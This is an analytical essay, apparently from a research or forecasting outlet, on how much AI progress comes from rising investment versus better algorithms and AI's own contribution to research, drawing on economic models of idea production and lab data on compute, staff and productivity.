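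McCandlish also said that outsiders have generally overestimated the compute behind Claude models. Some outside estimates are based on the number of chips a lab has or the size of its largest data centre. These estimates will be too high if the lab uses its chips mainly for experiments and customers, as Anthropic apparently does. The earlier estimate for GPT-4.5 was also based on the size of a data centre, so it could be too high for the same reason, although Anthropic's figures are not direct evidence about OpenAI's runs.

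Errors of this kind can also affect the measured rate of algorithmic progress. Overestimating every model's compute by the same factor wouldn't change the growth rate. But if outsiders' estimates were right for a 2023 model and ten times too high for a 2026 model, they would overstate annual compute growth by a factor of 2.15 and understate annual algorithmic progress by the same factor, so a measured sixfold gain would really be about 13-fold. The published estimates rely on many models besides Claude, and most of them predate 2026, so we can't apply this correction to them directly. However, later studies using inflated compute figures would overstate the contribution of spending.

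Kaplan also said that compute may still be the most important resource for AI research. The thesis that investment drives AI progress now depends on whether Anthropic's fast-growing spending on research and experiments produced the better algorithms.

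## Does algorithmic progress itself depend on rising investment?

Algorithmic progress probably depends in good part on rising investment. In the standard economic model of research, rising budgets account for a little over half of the improvement in AI algorithms over five years. Some of the largest improvements also save much compute only in large training runs. Both points support the view that investment drives AI progress, because they suggest that some of the gains credited to better algorithms are due to spending.

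### The law of idea production

Economists often describe research with a formula from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Earlier models had implied that an economy with more researchers would keep growing faster, which didn't match the record of industrialised countries. Jones' version allows for ideas getting harder to find. In the notation of Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the formula is:

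dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

For AI, A is algorithmic efficiency and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. R is research input, which includes researchers' work and the compute they use for experiments. The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, allows for duplicated effort. Doubling research input doubles the speed of improvement if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and δ is a constant that sets the units.

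Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, g_A:

g_A = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β

If β is above zero, every improvement in A makes the bottom of the fraction larger and slows further growth, unless research input rises to compensate. For g_A to stay the same, the top and bottom must grow at the same rate. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of research input, g_R, and the bottom grows at β times g_A. Setting the two equal gives:

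g_A = (λ ÷ β) × g_R

Algorithms can therefore improve by a steady percentage each year only if research input keeps growing. With constant input they would still improve, but the percentage would shrink each year.

Researchers have already found some of the easy gains in AI. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data, each of which can be discovered only once.

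In a numerical example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research input have both tripled each year, which makes λ ÷ β equal to 1. The table starts from that pace, sets both exponents to 1, and then varies how fast research input grows.

| Research input | Gain in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Total after five years |
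|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples every year | 3.0× | 3.0× | 3.0× | 3.0× | 243× |
| Doubles every year | 2.6× | 2.2× | 2.1× | 2.0× | 50× |
| Stays constant | 2.1× | 1.5× | 1.3× | 1.2× | 6.5× |

The ratio of the exponents determines the long-run pace of progress, but their size determines how quickly progress slows after a budget freeze. If both were 0.5, five years of constant input would bring a 14-fold gain instead of a 6.5-fold one.

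### Harder ideas and bigger budgets

Computer chips are the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Everywhere they looked, they found research effort rising sharply while each researcher achieved less.

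AI labs have expanded their research far faster than chip makers did. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, use OpenAI's accounts and staff numbers to estimate that, after ChatGPT came out, the company's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. They give compute a weight of about two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending, which means OpenAI's total research input grew 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, research input grows 18-fold in two and a half years, while chip research took more than four decades to grow that much.

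Over the same period, Ho and Whitfill assume that algorithms became three times as efficient each year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research input (1.1 ÷ 1.15 in logarithms) gives 0.96 for λ ÷ β, the ratio economists call the returns to research. At this value, doubling research input slightly less than doubles algorithmic efficiency. Estimates for other kinds of software come from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), and the table also includes estimates that Tadepalli collected.

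| Field | Source | Returns to research | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, from papers published | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Language models, from OpenAI's inputs | Ho and Whitfill | 0.96 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | – | 0.46–3.67 |
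| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | – | 0.25–3.10 |

With higher returns, a lab can keep up a given pace with slower growth in research input, but under all of these estimates the input still has to grow.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much of the progress came from rising budgets. A lab's experiment compute would have grown even on a constant budget, because chips gave about 1.43 times as much compute per dollar each year. With a two-thirds weight on compute, better chips alone would have raised research input by 27 per cent a year. With everything else as in the numerical case, algorithms would then have become 12 times as efficient in five years instead of 243 times. That is 3.5 doublings instead of 7.9, so rising budgets account for the other 4.4 doublings, or about 55 per cent of the total.

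If better algorithms tripled effective compute each year, bigger budgets for final training runs supplied 46 per cent of the growth in frontier effective compute. Crediting spending with 55 per cent of the growth that came from better algorithms raises its contribution to about 69 per cent. For a Claude model trained with 10^26 operations, three years after GPT-4, the same method raises spending's contribution from 11 per cent to about 42 per cent. The increase is smaller than it would be over five years, because a lab that freezes its budget keeps making good progress for the first few years.

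These percentages are only reliable if the formula and the data are. Ho and Whitfill point out that counting only a lab's own staff and chips leaves out the research it gets from elsewhere. The transformer, for instance, relies on residual connections, an idea that came from computer vision. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the labs, so including it would lower the measured growth of research input and raise the estimated returns. Labs' budgets would then matter less.

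Dividing growth rates can also err the other way and overstate the returns. Erdil and colleagues found that it probably does so by a lot in computer chess, where they had their best data. If the same is true for language models, labs' budgets need to grow even faster than the table suggests. The formula also may not apply at all, because economists designed it for whole economies in which research grows by a few per cent a year, and nobody has tested it on a field where research input triples.

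### Gains that appear only at scale

In Jones' formula, a better algorithm improves efficiency by the same factor whatever the size of the training run. If most important methods are instead like the transformer, which improves efficiency more in larger runs, algorithmic progress depends on rising investment even when the ideas cost nothing to find.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's 2024 paper had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. Together, the changes and the move from the LSTM to the transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate results had predicted 21.7-fold, so the improvements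 partly overlap. Adding published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brings the total to about 76-fold, which is still nearly 300 times smaller than Ho's estimate.

Larger training runs account for most of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to a run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which was typical of notable models in 2023. At that size, moving from the LSTM to an early transformer gives a 352-fold gain, and a better balance between model size and data gives another 3.7-fold. The overall gain is 3,360-fold. An earlier version of the paper put the total above 20,000-fold for a somewhat larger run, so the estimate is sensitive to the assumptions. In a run of only 10^16 operations, the gain could be as low as 20-fold. On these figures, more than three-fifths of the doublings in algorithmic efficiency appeared only because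 developers trained bigger models.

Measured efficiency can grow even when nobody has discovered anything. Suppose a lab trains a bigger transformer with mixture of experts every year, using the same methods. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, because the transformer's advantage widens with scale, but it stays at twice the efficiency of an ordinary transformer.

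Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme formula to show what such algorithms would mean for a lab that stopped buying compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, to 1,000, adds nothing until the lab trains with more compute. Real algorithms depend less strictly on compute. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach finds that algorithms still improve about 1.6-fold a year when model size and the amount of data stay fixed. Measured in doublings, that is a little over two-fifths of a threefold yearly gain.

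Few researchers have tried to scale up LSTMs, so better-tuned ones might narrow the gap with transformers. The two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the gain even if the measured difference in scaling between LSTMs and transformers were off by a quarter in either direction. A more serious limitation is that the study ends in 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that models improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily than algorithms that need scale. Anthropic later disclosed that most of its 2026 models took little compute, which supports this. Scale-dependent methods probably explain the progress of the 2010s and early 2020s better than they explain recent progress.

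### Finding the methods, and DeepSeek-V3

Researchers may also need large runs to discover which methods work. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) divides algorithms into those that help at every scale and those that help only with a lot of compute. Josephson's team tested several on a small version of GPT-2. Three that help at every scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold, while published estimates for the transformer at large scale are 10- to 50-fold. The value of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, was hard to see in 2019 because researchers tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare. It became important only when models grew.

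The opposite mistake is also common. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A lab with only small machines would miss some good ideas and waste effort on bad ones.

DeepSeek-V3 helps test how much algorithmic progress depends on rising investment, because US export controls limited its Chinese developer's access to the best chips. According to Josephson, its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million GPU-hours on the more powerful H100 and performed no better. At $2 per GPU-hour for either chip, the runs would cost about $6 million and $62 million, excluding the research behind each model.

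DeepSeek did this mainly with better methods, including mixture of experts, a form of attention that uses less memory, and lower-precision arithmetic for some calculations. Josephson argues that the most important of these work best at scale. A lab with a tenth of its rivals' compute could therefore still make large advances, but one limited to training runs as small as those of 2019 would probably gain little from the same ideas.

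Tom Davidson has objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though each frontier run takes up more of the world's chips, leaving room for fewer such runs. Josephson replies that "small" experiments now use much more hardware. A minor experiment at a leading lab may use hundreds of H100s, more than most academics can get for their largest. Davidson also gives a reason why algorithmic progress might depend on rising investment. When hardware grows quickly, researchers keep reaching scales at which nobody has designed algorithms before, and each new scale may offer new easy discoveries, which would run out if budgets stopped growing.

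### Researchers or compute?

Labs spend money on both researchers and compute, and people disagree about which one limits algorithmic progress. A lab could keep improving its algorithms without many more chips if its researchers can make up for missing compute by choosing experiments more carefully. But if every idea needs a large test, extra researchers would soon be waiting for compute.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which captures how readily a company swaps one input for another when relative prices change. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes. Below 1, they are complements, and at 0 the company needs them in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from data for 2014 to 2024, using the equation:

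ln(K ÷ L) = constant + σ × ln(w ÷ r)

K is research compute, L is staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If σ is 2 and the price of compute halves relative to wages, the lab uses four times as much compute per employee.

They estimated an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58 between compute and researchers, which makes the two strong substitutes. They then tried a version that replaced compute with the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its best AI model, and estimated σ at −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value near zero would make experiments and researchers almost perfect complements.

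The two results differ because compute became cheaper while experiments near the frontier became more expensive. As the price of compute fell, labs bought much more of it per employee and spent a larger share of their budgets on it, as we would expect if compute could replace people. But frontier models grew so fast that the cost of one full-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Labs kept paying for these experiments, which is consistent with the experiments being essential.

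The data are too weak to show which of the two versions is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. The largest problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no historical data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same for every lab in every year, even though that number is one of the two inputs whose effect they were trying to measure. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

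The ratio of compute to researchers has changed enormously since 2014, yet neither became so scarce that progress stopped. This is hard to explain if labs need raw compute and researchers in fixed proportions. But the argument doesn't apply to frontier-sized experiments, which needed more compute as frontier models grew over the same period.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* suggests that better algorithms could ease a shortage of compute by reducing the compute that experiments and training runs need. This works if a lab keeps its models at the same level of ability. If it uses the savings to train a more capable model, each full-sized experiment still takes as much compute as before, so the lab can't run more of them.

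The most plausible answer lies between the extremes. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula equivalent to a σ of about 0.83, under which an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would speed up algorithmic progress at most about 30-fold. A σ of 1 removes this ceiling, but with Ho and Whitfill's two-thirds weight on compute, tripling the number of researchers alone raises research input by only 44 per cent.

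Cunningham and colleagues propose that labs give teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare their results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The dispute matters less than it seems to for the progress made so far, because experiments and research labour both cost money. A lab that replaced experiments with careful thought would still have had to pay people to do the thinking. The dispute matters much more if AI can supply research labour without a matching rise in the wage bill, since labs could then increase labour cheaply and would need to know how much progress the extra labour alone would bring.

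### Why cheaper algorithms have raised spending

Better algorithms also affect investment. In early 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, many commentators predicted that labs would need fewer chips because algorithms had become more efficient. Epoch AI argued in an essay that spending would rise instead, and hyperscaler capex grew by more than 70 per cent that year.

If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year and chips give 1.43 times as much compute per dollar, a model that cost $100 million to train can be matched a year later for about $23 million. Frontier labs have instead raised the cost of their largest runs about 3.5-fold a year, enough to take a $100 million run to $350 million in one year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that efficiency gains go entirely into smarter models, "limited only by the company's financial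 resources".

The Epoch AI essay gives two reasons why labs behave this way. First, a better algorithm raises the performance a lab can expect from any budget, including one larger than anyone has yet spent, so a huge run becomes a better investment. DeepSeek's methods had this effect because they should also work in runs much larger than DeepSeek's own, while distillation mostly doesn't have it. Second, cheaper AI can replace more of what customers now pay for, especially human work. If customers switch to AI readily enough, their total spending on it rises even as the price falls.

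People often call this the Jevons paradox, the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase the total amount consumed. The effect doesn't always occur. Farmers and cities have often used more water after becoming more efficient with it, but drivers with more fuel-efficient cars have mostly spent less on fuel. In AI, efficiency and spending have both risen, but that doesn't prove that one caused the other. It shows only that any savings were smaller than the spending increases from other causes, such as competition between labs and investors' hopes for future products.

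Spending on ordinary computing has both risen and fallen as a share of US GDP while computers got cheaper. The inflation-adjusted price of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006, according to the economist William Nordhaus's figures, cited in the essay. Until 2000, spending rose as prices fell, and computing infrastructure grew from almost nothing to about 1 per cent of GDP. Its share declined after the dot-com crash, although prices kept falling. One likely explanation is that most people who wanted a computer or a phone already had one, and a second added little.

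The same could happen to AI if most customers had a model good enough for everything they wanted to do. A threefold gain in efficiency would then let labs cut their budgets. Under Jones' formula, research input would stop growing and algorithms would improve more slowly.

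## Has AI begun to drive its own progress?

AI contributed little to its own progress before 2025. By late 2026 it was probably speeding up research a lot at Anthropic and somewhat less at OpenAI, but nobody has shown that this could continue without more and more compute.

AI can take part in AI research to different degrees. As a tool, it writes code or finds bugs for a person who still runs the project. It can also do whole research tasks, such as launching an experiment, monitoring it overnight and reporting the result. In a closed loop, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI does so much of the research that each model speeds up work on the next, which speeds up the work after that by even more. Useful tools can speed up research without creating this loop. If a tool makes research 20 per cent faster and then stops improving, progress stays 20 per cent faster but doesn't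 keep accelerating.

### The speed-up of 2024

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after that. Epoch AI took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, kept the 17 that had set a new record, and found the date at which two joined straight lines fitted their scores best. The second line was 1.85 times as steep as the first, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.3 to 3.1. The change could have come at any time from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch compared this fit only with a single straight line, so progress may have sped up gradually rather than at one date.

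AI systems doing research can't have caused this. One measure of a model's ability to work alone is its time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. In April 2024 the best models had time horizons of six to nine minutes, far too short for them to take over much research. Claude Opus 4.5 reached nearly five hours in November 2025.

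Reasoning models are a much better explanation for the recent acceleration in AI capabilities than AI driving its own progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, and the best fit for those three was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Labs began using more reinforcement learning and more inference compute at about the same time, so the data can't separate their effects.

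The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and labs haven't concentrated on that kind of work. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that showed a speed-up rely mostly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check.

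AI progress nearly doubled in speed because people found a new way to train models and labs devoted compute to it. A later doubling isn't evidence that AI is driving its own progress unless we can rule out another change of that kind.

### AI as a tool

The best early evidence on AI as a research tool comes from trials with software developers. In early 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers do some tasks with AI and others without, and they took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). In a later trial, which METR (2026) reported in February, developers from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI and new recruits took 4 per cent less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by late 2025, and that the later trial may have missed the people and tasks that gained most. The tools used in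 both trials are now long out of date.

People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew that developers in the earlier trial had overestimated their gains. By October 2026, Anthropic employees using its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered this very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because staff gave quick answers in informal polls and because speeding up an employee's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

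Code output has risen too. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the increase still implies researchers got more than twice as much done, provided the new code is as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. The size of the gain depends heavily on how much code matters to research. If code has a weight of one-third in research output, eight times as much code doubles that output (8^(1/3) = 2). If the weight is one-sixth, output rises by only 41 per cent.

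### AI doing whole research tasks

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on AI doing research tasks alone. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Some of the increase may come from researchers giving the agents different tasks.

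Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models. The work that agents do badly therefore limits how much they speed up the whole process. Staff also told OpenAI that seemingly finished work could need a lot of correction, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

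The ideas still came mostly from people. Researchers in pretraining credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One reported having an idea that began to work well only after Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Researchers who worked on later training stages and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

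OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40 per cent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its compute. We can turn these answers into a rough estimate of how much the agents help. Suppose research output follows a formula like Tadepalli's, in which the powers of labour and compute add up to 1. Losing 40 per cent of the labour then does the same damage as losing 30 per cent of the compute if labour's power is 0.41 and compute's is 0.59:

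0.6^0.41 ≈ 0.7^0.59 ≈ 0.81

A team without the agents would do about 81 per cent as much research, so the agents raise output by about 23 per cent. This estimate is rough, because the questions were hypothetical and people may value colleagues for reasons other than output, but it is far below the gains people report for their own work.

AI is also getting better at deciding which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from programming by giving 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing training data. Each model proposed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them on one H100 chip for up to 40 hours, and the model interpreted the results. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and their best attempt set the standard.

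Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less computing time than the best experts to reach the same score, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' on average. This efficiency doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The quality of the final result, however, has doubled every 14.6 months both before and after that date.

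Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves, and picked ones with quick, clear feedback. A model's ability to choose problems is harder to test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' judgements about which of two AI safety research proposals was better with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent and a human expert would agree about 77 per cent of the time.

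Real work also seems harder for AI than test tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can handle in practice are much shorter than benchmark trends imply. He finds that the length of real tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasters had projected.

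### Claude Mythos Preview: a bigger model or a faster lab?

Training a larger model can produce a sudden jump in capability that looks like self-improvement. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored about 161 on the company's own version of the capabilities index. That was eight points above Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months.

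The estimated acceleration depends on where the new trend starts. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives two of Anthropic's estimates. Progress became 4.28 times as fast if the trend changed at Opus 4.6, or 1.86 times as fast if it changed one model earlier, at Opus 4.5. There were too few later models to tell which estimate was better.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd considered four explanations for the jump. It might have been a fluke or Anthropic catching up with its rivals, since outside estimates put Mythos close to the existing trend on Epoch's index. Anthropic might have increased training compute by an unusual amount. AI might have picked up general skills that help with long tasks of every kind. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much faster.

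Todd thought the first two were the most plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times as large. If Anthropic trained it on the same amount of text, it needed about five times the compute. That is roughly a year's growth at the frontier's usual pace, so a lab can't repeat such a step every two months.

The estimated gains from using AI in research were far too small to explain progress three times as fast. Mythos couldn't have helped much with its own early development, so any help came mainly from Opus 4.6, which Anthropic's researchers said made them about twice as productive. Even with Mythos, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that labour productivity rose only about 1.6-fold, not the fourfold that staff reported. Todd calculated that a 1.6-fold gain would speed up progress only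 about 1.2-fold, because research also needs compute.

A sharp rise in code output is similarly ambiguous, because a much larger model writes more and better code whether or not earlier models sped up its development. More code won't finish a data centre sooner, but it can help researchers with enough compute for experiments find algorithms that need fewer chips.

### Anthropic's faster progress since October 2025

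By November, it was harder to argue that the faster progress had been a one-off jump. METR studied Anthropic's research, including scores for newer models the company hadn't released, and found that the faster progress had continued. It estimated progress at 1.9 times the earlier pace (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), compared with about 1.7 times in earlier data without the newest models. As thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single step and that nothing else had changed.

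METR also considered causes other than AI. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. But METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Like the measures of the 2024 speed-up, the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in general ability. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. Given these uncertainties, METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

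If AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration, as METR estimates, it caused about 38 per cent of current progress. This assumes that the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 1.9, so that AI added 0.72 (80 per cent of the 0.9 increase). Tadepalli estimates that AI caused under half of the acceleration, which would make its share of current progress less than 24 per cent. On either estimate, most of Anthropic's progress in 2026 would have happened without AI's help.

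Even so, this is a large change in a short time. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one, and said in August that its models hadn't reached it. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models already had. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's findings and said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

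OpenAI's figures show a much smaller acceleration. Its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch's index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is 17 per cent more than Epoch's figure of 14 points a year for the whole frontier since late 2024, and some of the difference may come from the different data.

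### When could the loop sustain itself?

If a lab automated all its research labour and then stopped adding compute, each gain in algorithmic efficiency would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find further gains. But ideas would also get harder to find. Whether progress sped up or slowed down would depend on which effect was larger.

In the law of idea production, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to R^λ ÷ A^β, where R is research input and A is algorithmic efficiency. Let w be the weight of labour in research input, with the rest of the weight on experiment compute. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies research input by 2^w and the top of the fraction by 2^(wλ). It multiplies the bottom by 2^β. Progress therefore speeds up if wλ is greater than β, or:

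w × (λ ÷ β) > 1

If the product is below 1, AI researchers still find improvements, but each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last.

We can estimate the product from the growth rates that Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI's staff and compute. The table shows the estimates for different weights on labour and for threefold and sixfold yearly gains from algorithms.

| Weight of labour | Basis for the weight | Algorithms gain 3× a year | Algorithms gain 6× a year |
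|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Experiments don't limit research | 1.32 | 2.15 |
| 0.55 | Tadepalli's formula | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| 0.41 | OpenAI's staff survey | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| 0.33 | Ho and Whitfill | 0.32 | 0.52 |

The loop sustains itself only if labour is nearly all that matters, or if algorithms have improved faster than sixfold a year. Naam is more pessimistic, estimating in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

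These figures could be too low because they count only the number of AI researchers, and better algorithms also make each researcher more capable. If doubling efficiency produced four times as much useful research labour instead of twice as much, every figure in the table would double, and the loop would be above 1 in both columns with Tadepalli's weight.

Better judgement also eases the shortage of experiments. A researcher who learns the same amount in half the computing time has, in effect, a chip twice as fast. Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model, and assumed the recent trend would continue. The estimated chance that improving research judgement alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 per cent. But the higher estimate relies on the measure that doubled every three months. Final scores on the same problems showed no acceleration,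 so 88 per cent is probably too high.

The table may also be too generous. It assumes that labour can partly replace compute, but there may be no substitute for full-sized experiments. It also counts all past algorithmic progress, but some of those gains appeared only because training runs grew, so a lab with fixed compute wouldn't get them.

METR saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would seriously limit Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its view of the limits changed several times during the study. Anthropic's compute is also growing very quickly, so the finding can't show what would happen if compute were fixed.

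The condition probably wasn't met in late 2026, because the table assumes that AI does all the work and people still supplied most of the ideas. Whether full automation would meet it is still unknown, and depends mainly on how much research relies on experiments.

### Research labour that a lab can buy

AI can greatly speed up research without a self-sustaining loop, as long as labs keep adding compute. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the total amount of thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the amount done by people. Much of that growth comes from more chips, so it depends on investment as well as on better AI.

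OpenAI's researchers are rapidly increasing their use of AI. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Over 250 working days, that would be $600,000 a year, although it costs OpenAI less to provide. The top tenth of researchers each used at least $23,000 a day. Agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher every day, eleven times as much as in May.

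A lab gets more research from AI either by running more of it or by running better AI:

growth in AI research labour = growth in compute used by agents × growth in research done per unit of compute

Investment pays for the growth in compute, and only the growth in research per unit of compute can come from self-improvement. If a lab gives its agents four times as much compute and each unit of compute does twice as much research, AI research labour grows eightfold, or three doublings. Two of those doublings come from spending, but everything the agents discovered would be counted under better algorithms in the growth identity.

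Better chips also increase the supply of AI researchers, and people still find many of the improvements that make AI more useful. So even the gain in research per unit of compute isn't all self-improvement. Unlike human labour, AI labour gets cheaper as algorithms improve. A lab may be able to run twice as many AI researchers each year on the same budget, which it couldn't do with human researchers without halving their pay.

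Agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers were running a record number of experiments each, but that the company's compute had also grown a lot. OpenAI expects compute to become a tighter limit as AI removes other limits.

### Telling spending and self-improvement apart

In the most direct test, a lab would give its newest agents to randomly chosen teams and older agents to the rest. Every team would have the same total compute, including what its agents use. If the teams with the newest agents made faster progress, the cause would be better AI rather than extra spending.

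Pauses in research make poor natural experiments because labs find other uses for the chips. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August 2026, the compute used for one kind of training on them fell by 59 per cent in a week. About 85 per cent of the freed compute went to other models, so total research compute hardly changed.

Rising chip prices could be another sign, because labs should be willing to pay more for chips if better algorithms make each one do more valuable work. Todd noted that the price of renting compute, which usually falls by about 30 per cent a year, rose by 30 per cent in four months in early 2026. But a rush of new customers would also raise prices, and Anthropic's revenue was growing extremely fast at the time.

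Comparisons over time may be more useful. A lab could hold the size of its test runs constant, measure how much its algorithms improve each quarter, and record how much compute its researchers and agents used to find the improvements. If spending drives the progress, it should slow when research compute stops growing. If AI drives it, the lab should keep finding improvements at the same rate or faster with the same compute, and the rate should rise after each new internal model comes into use.

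## How high can the share go?

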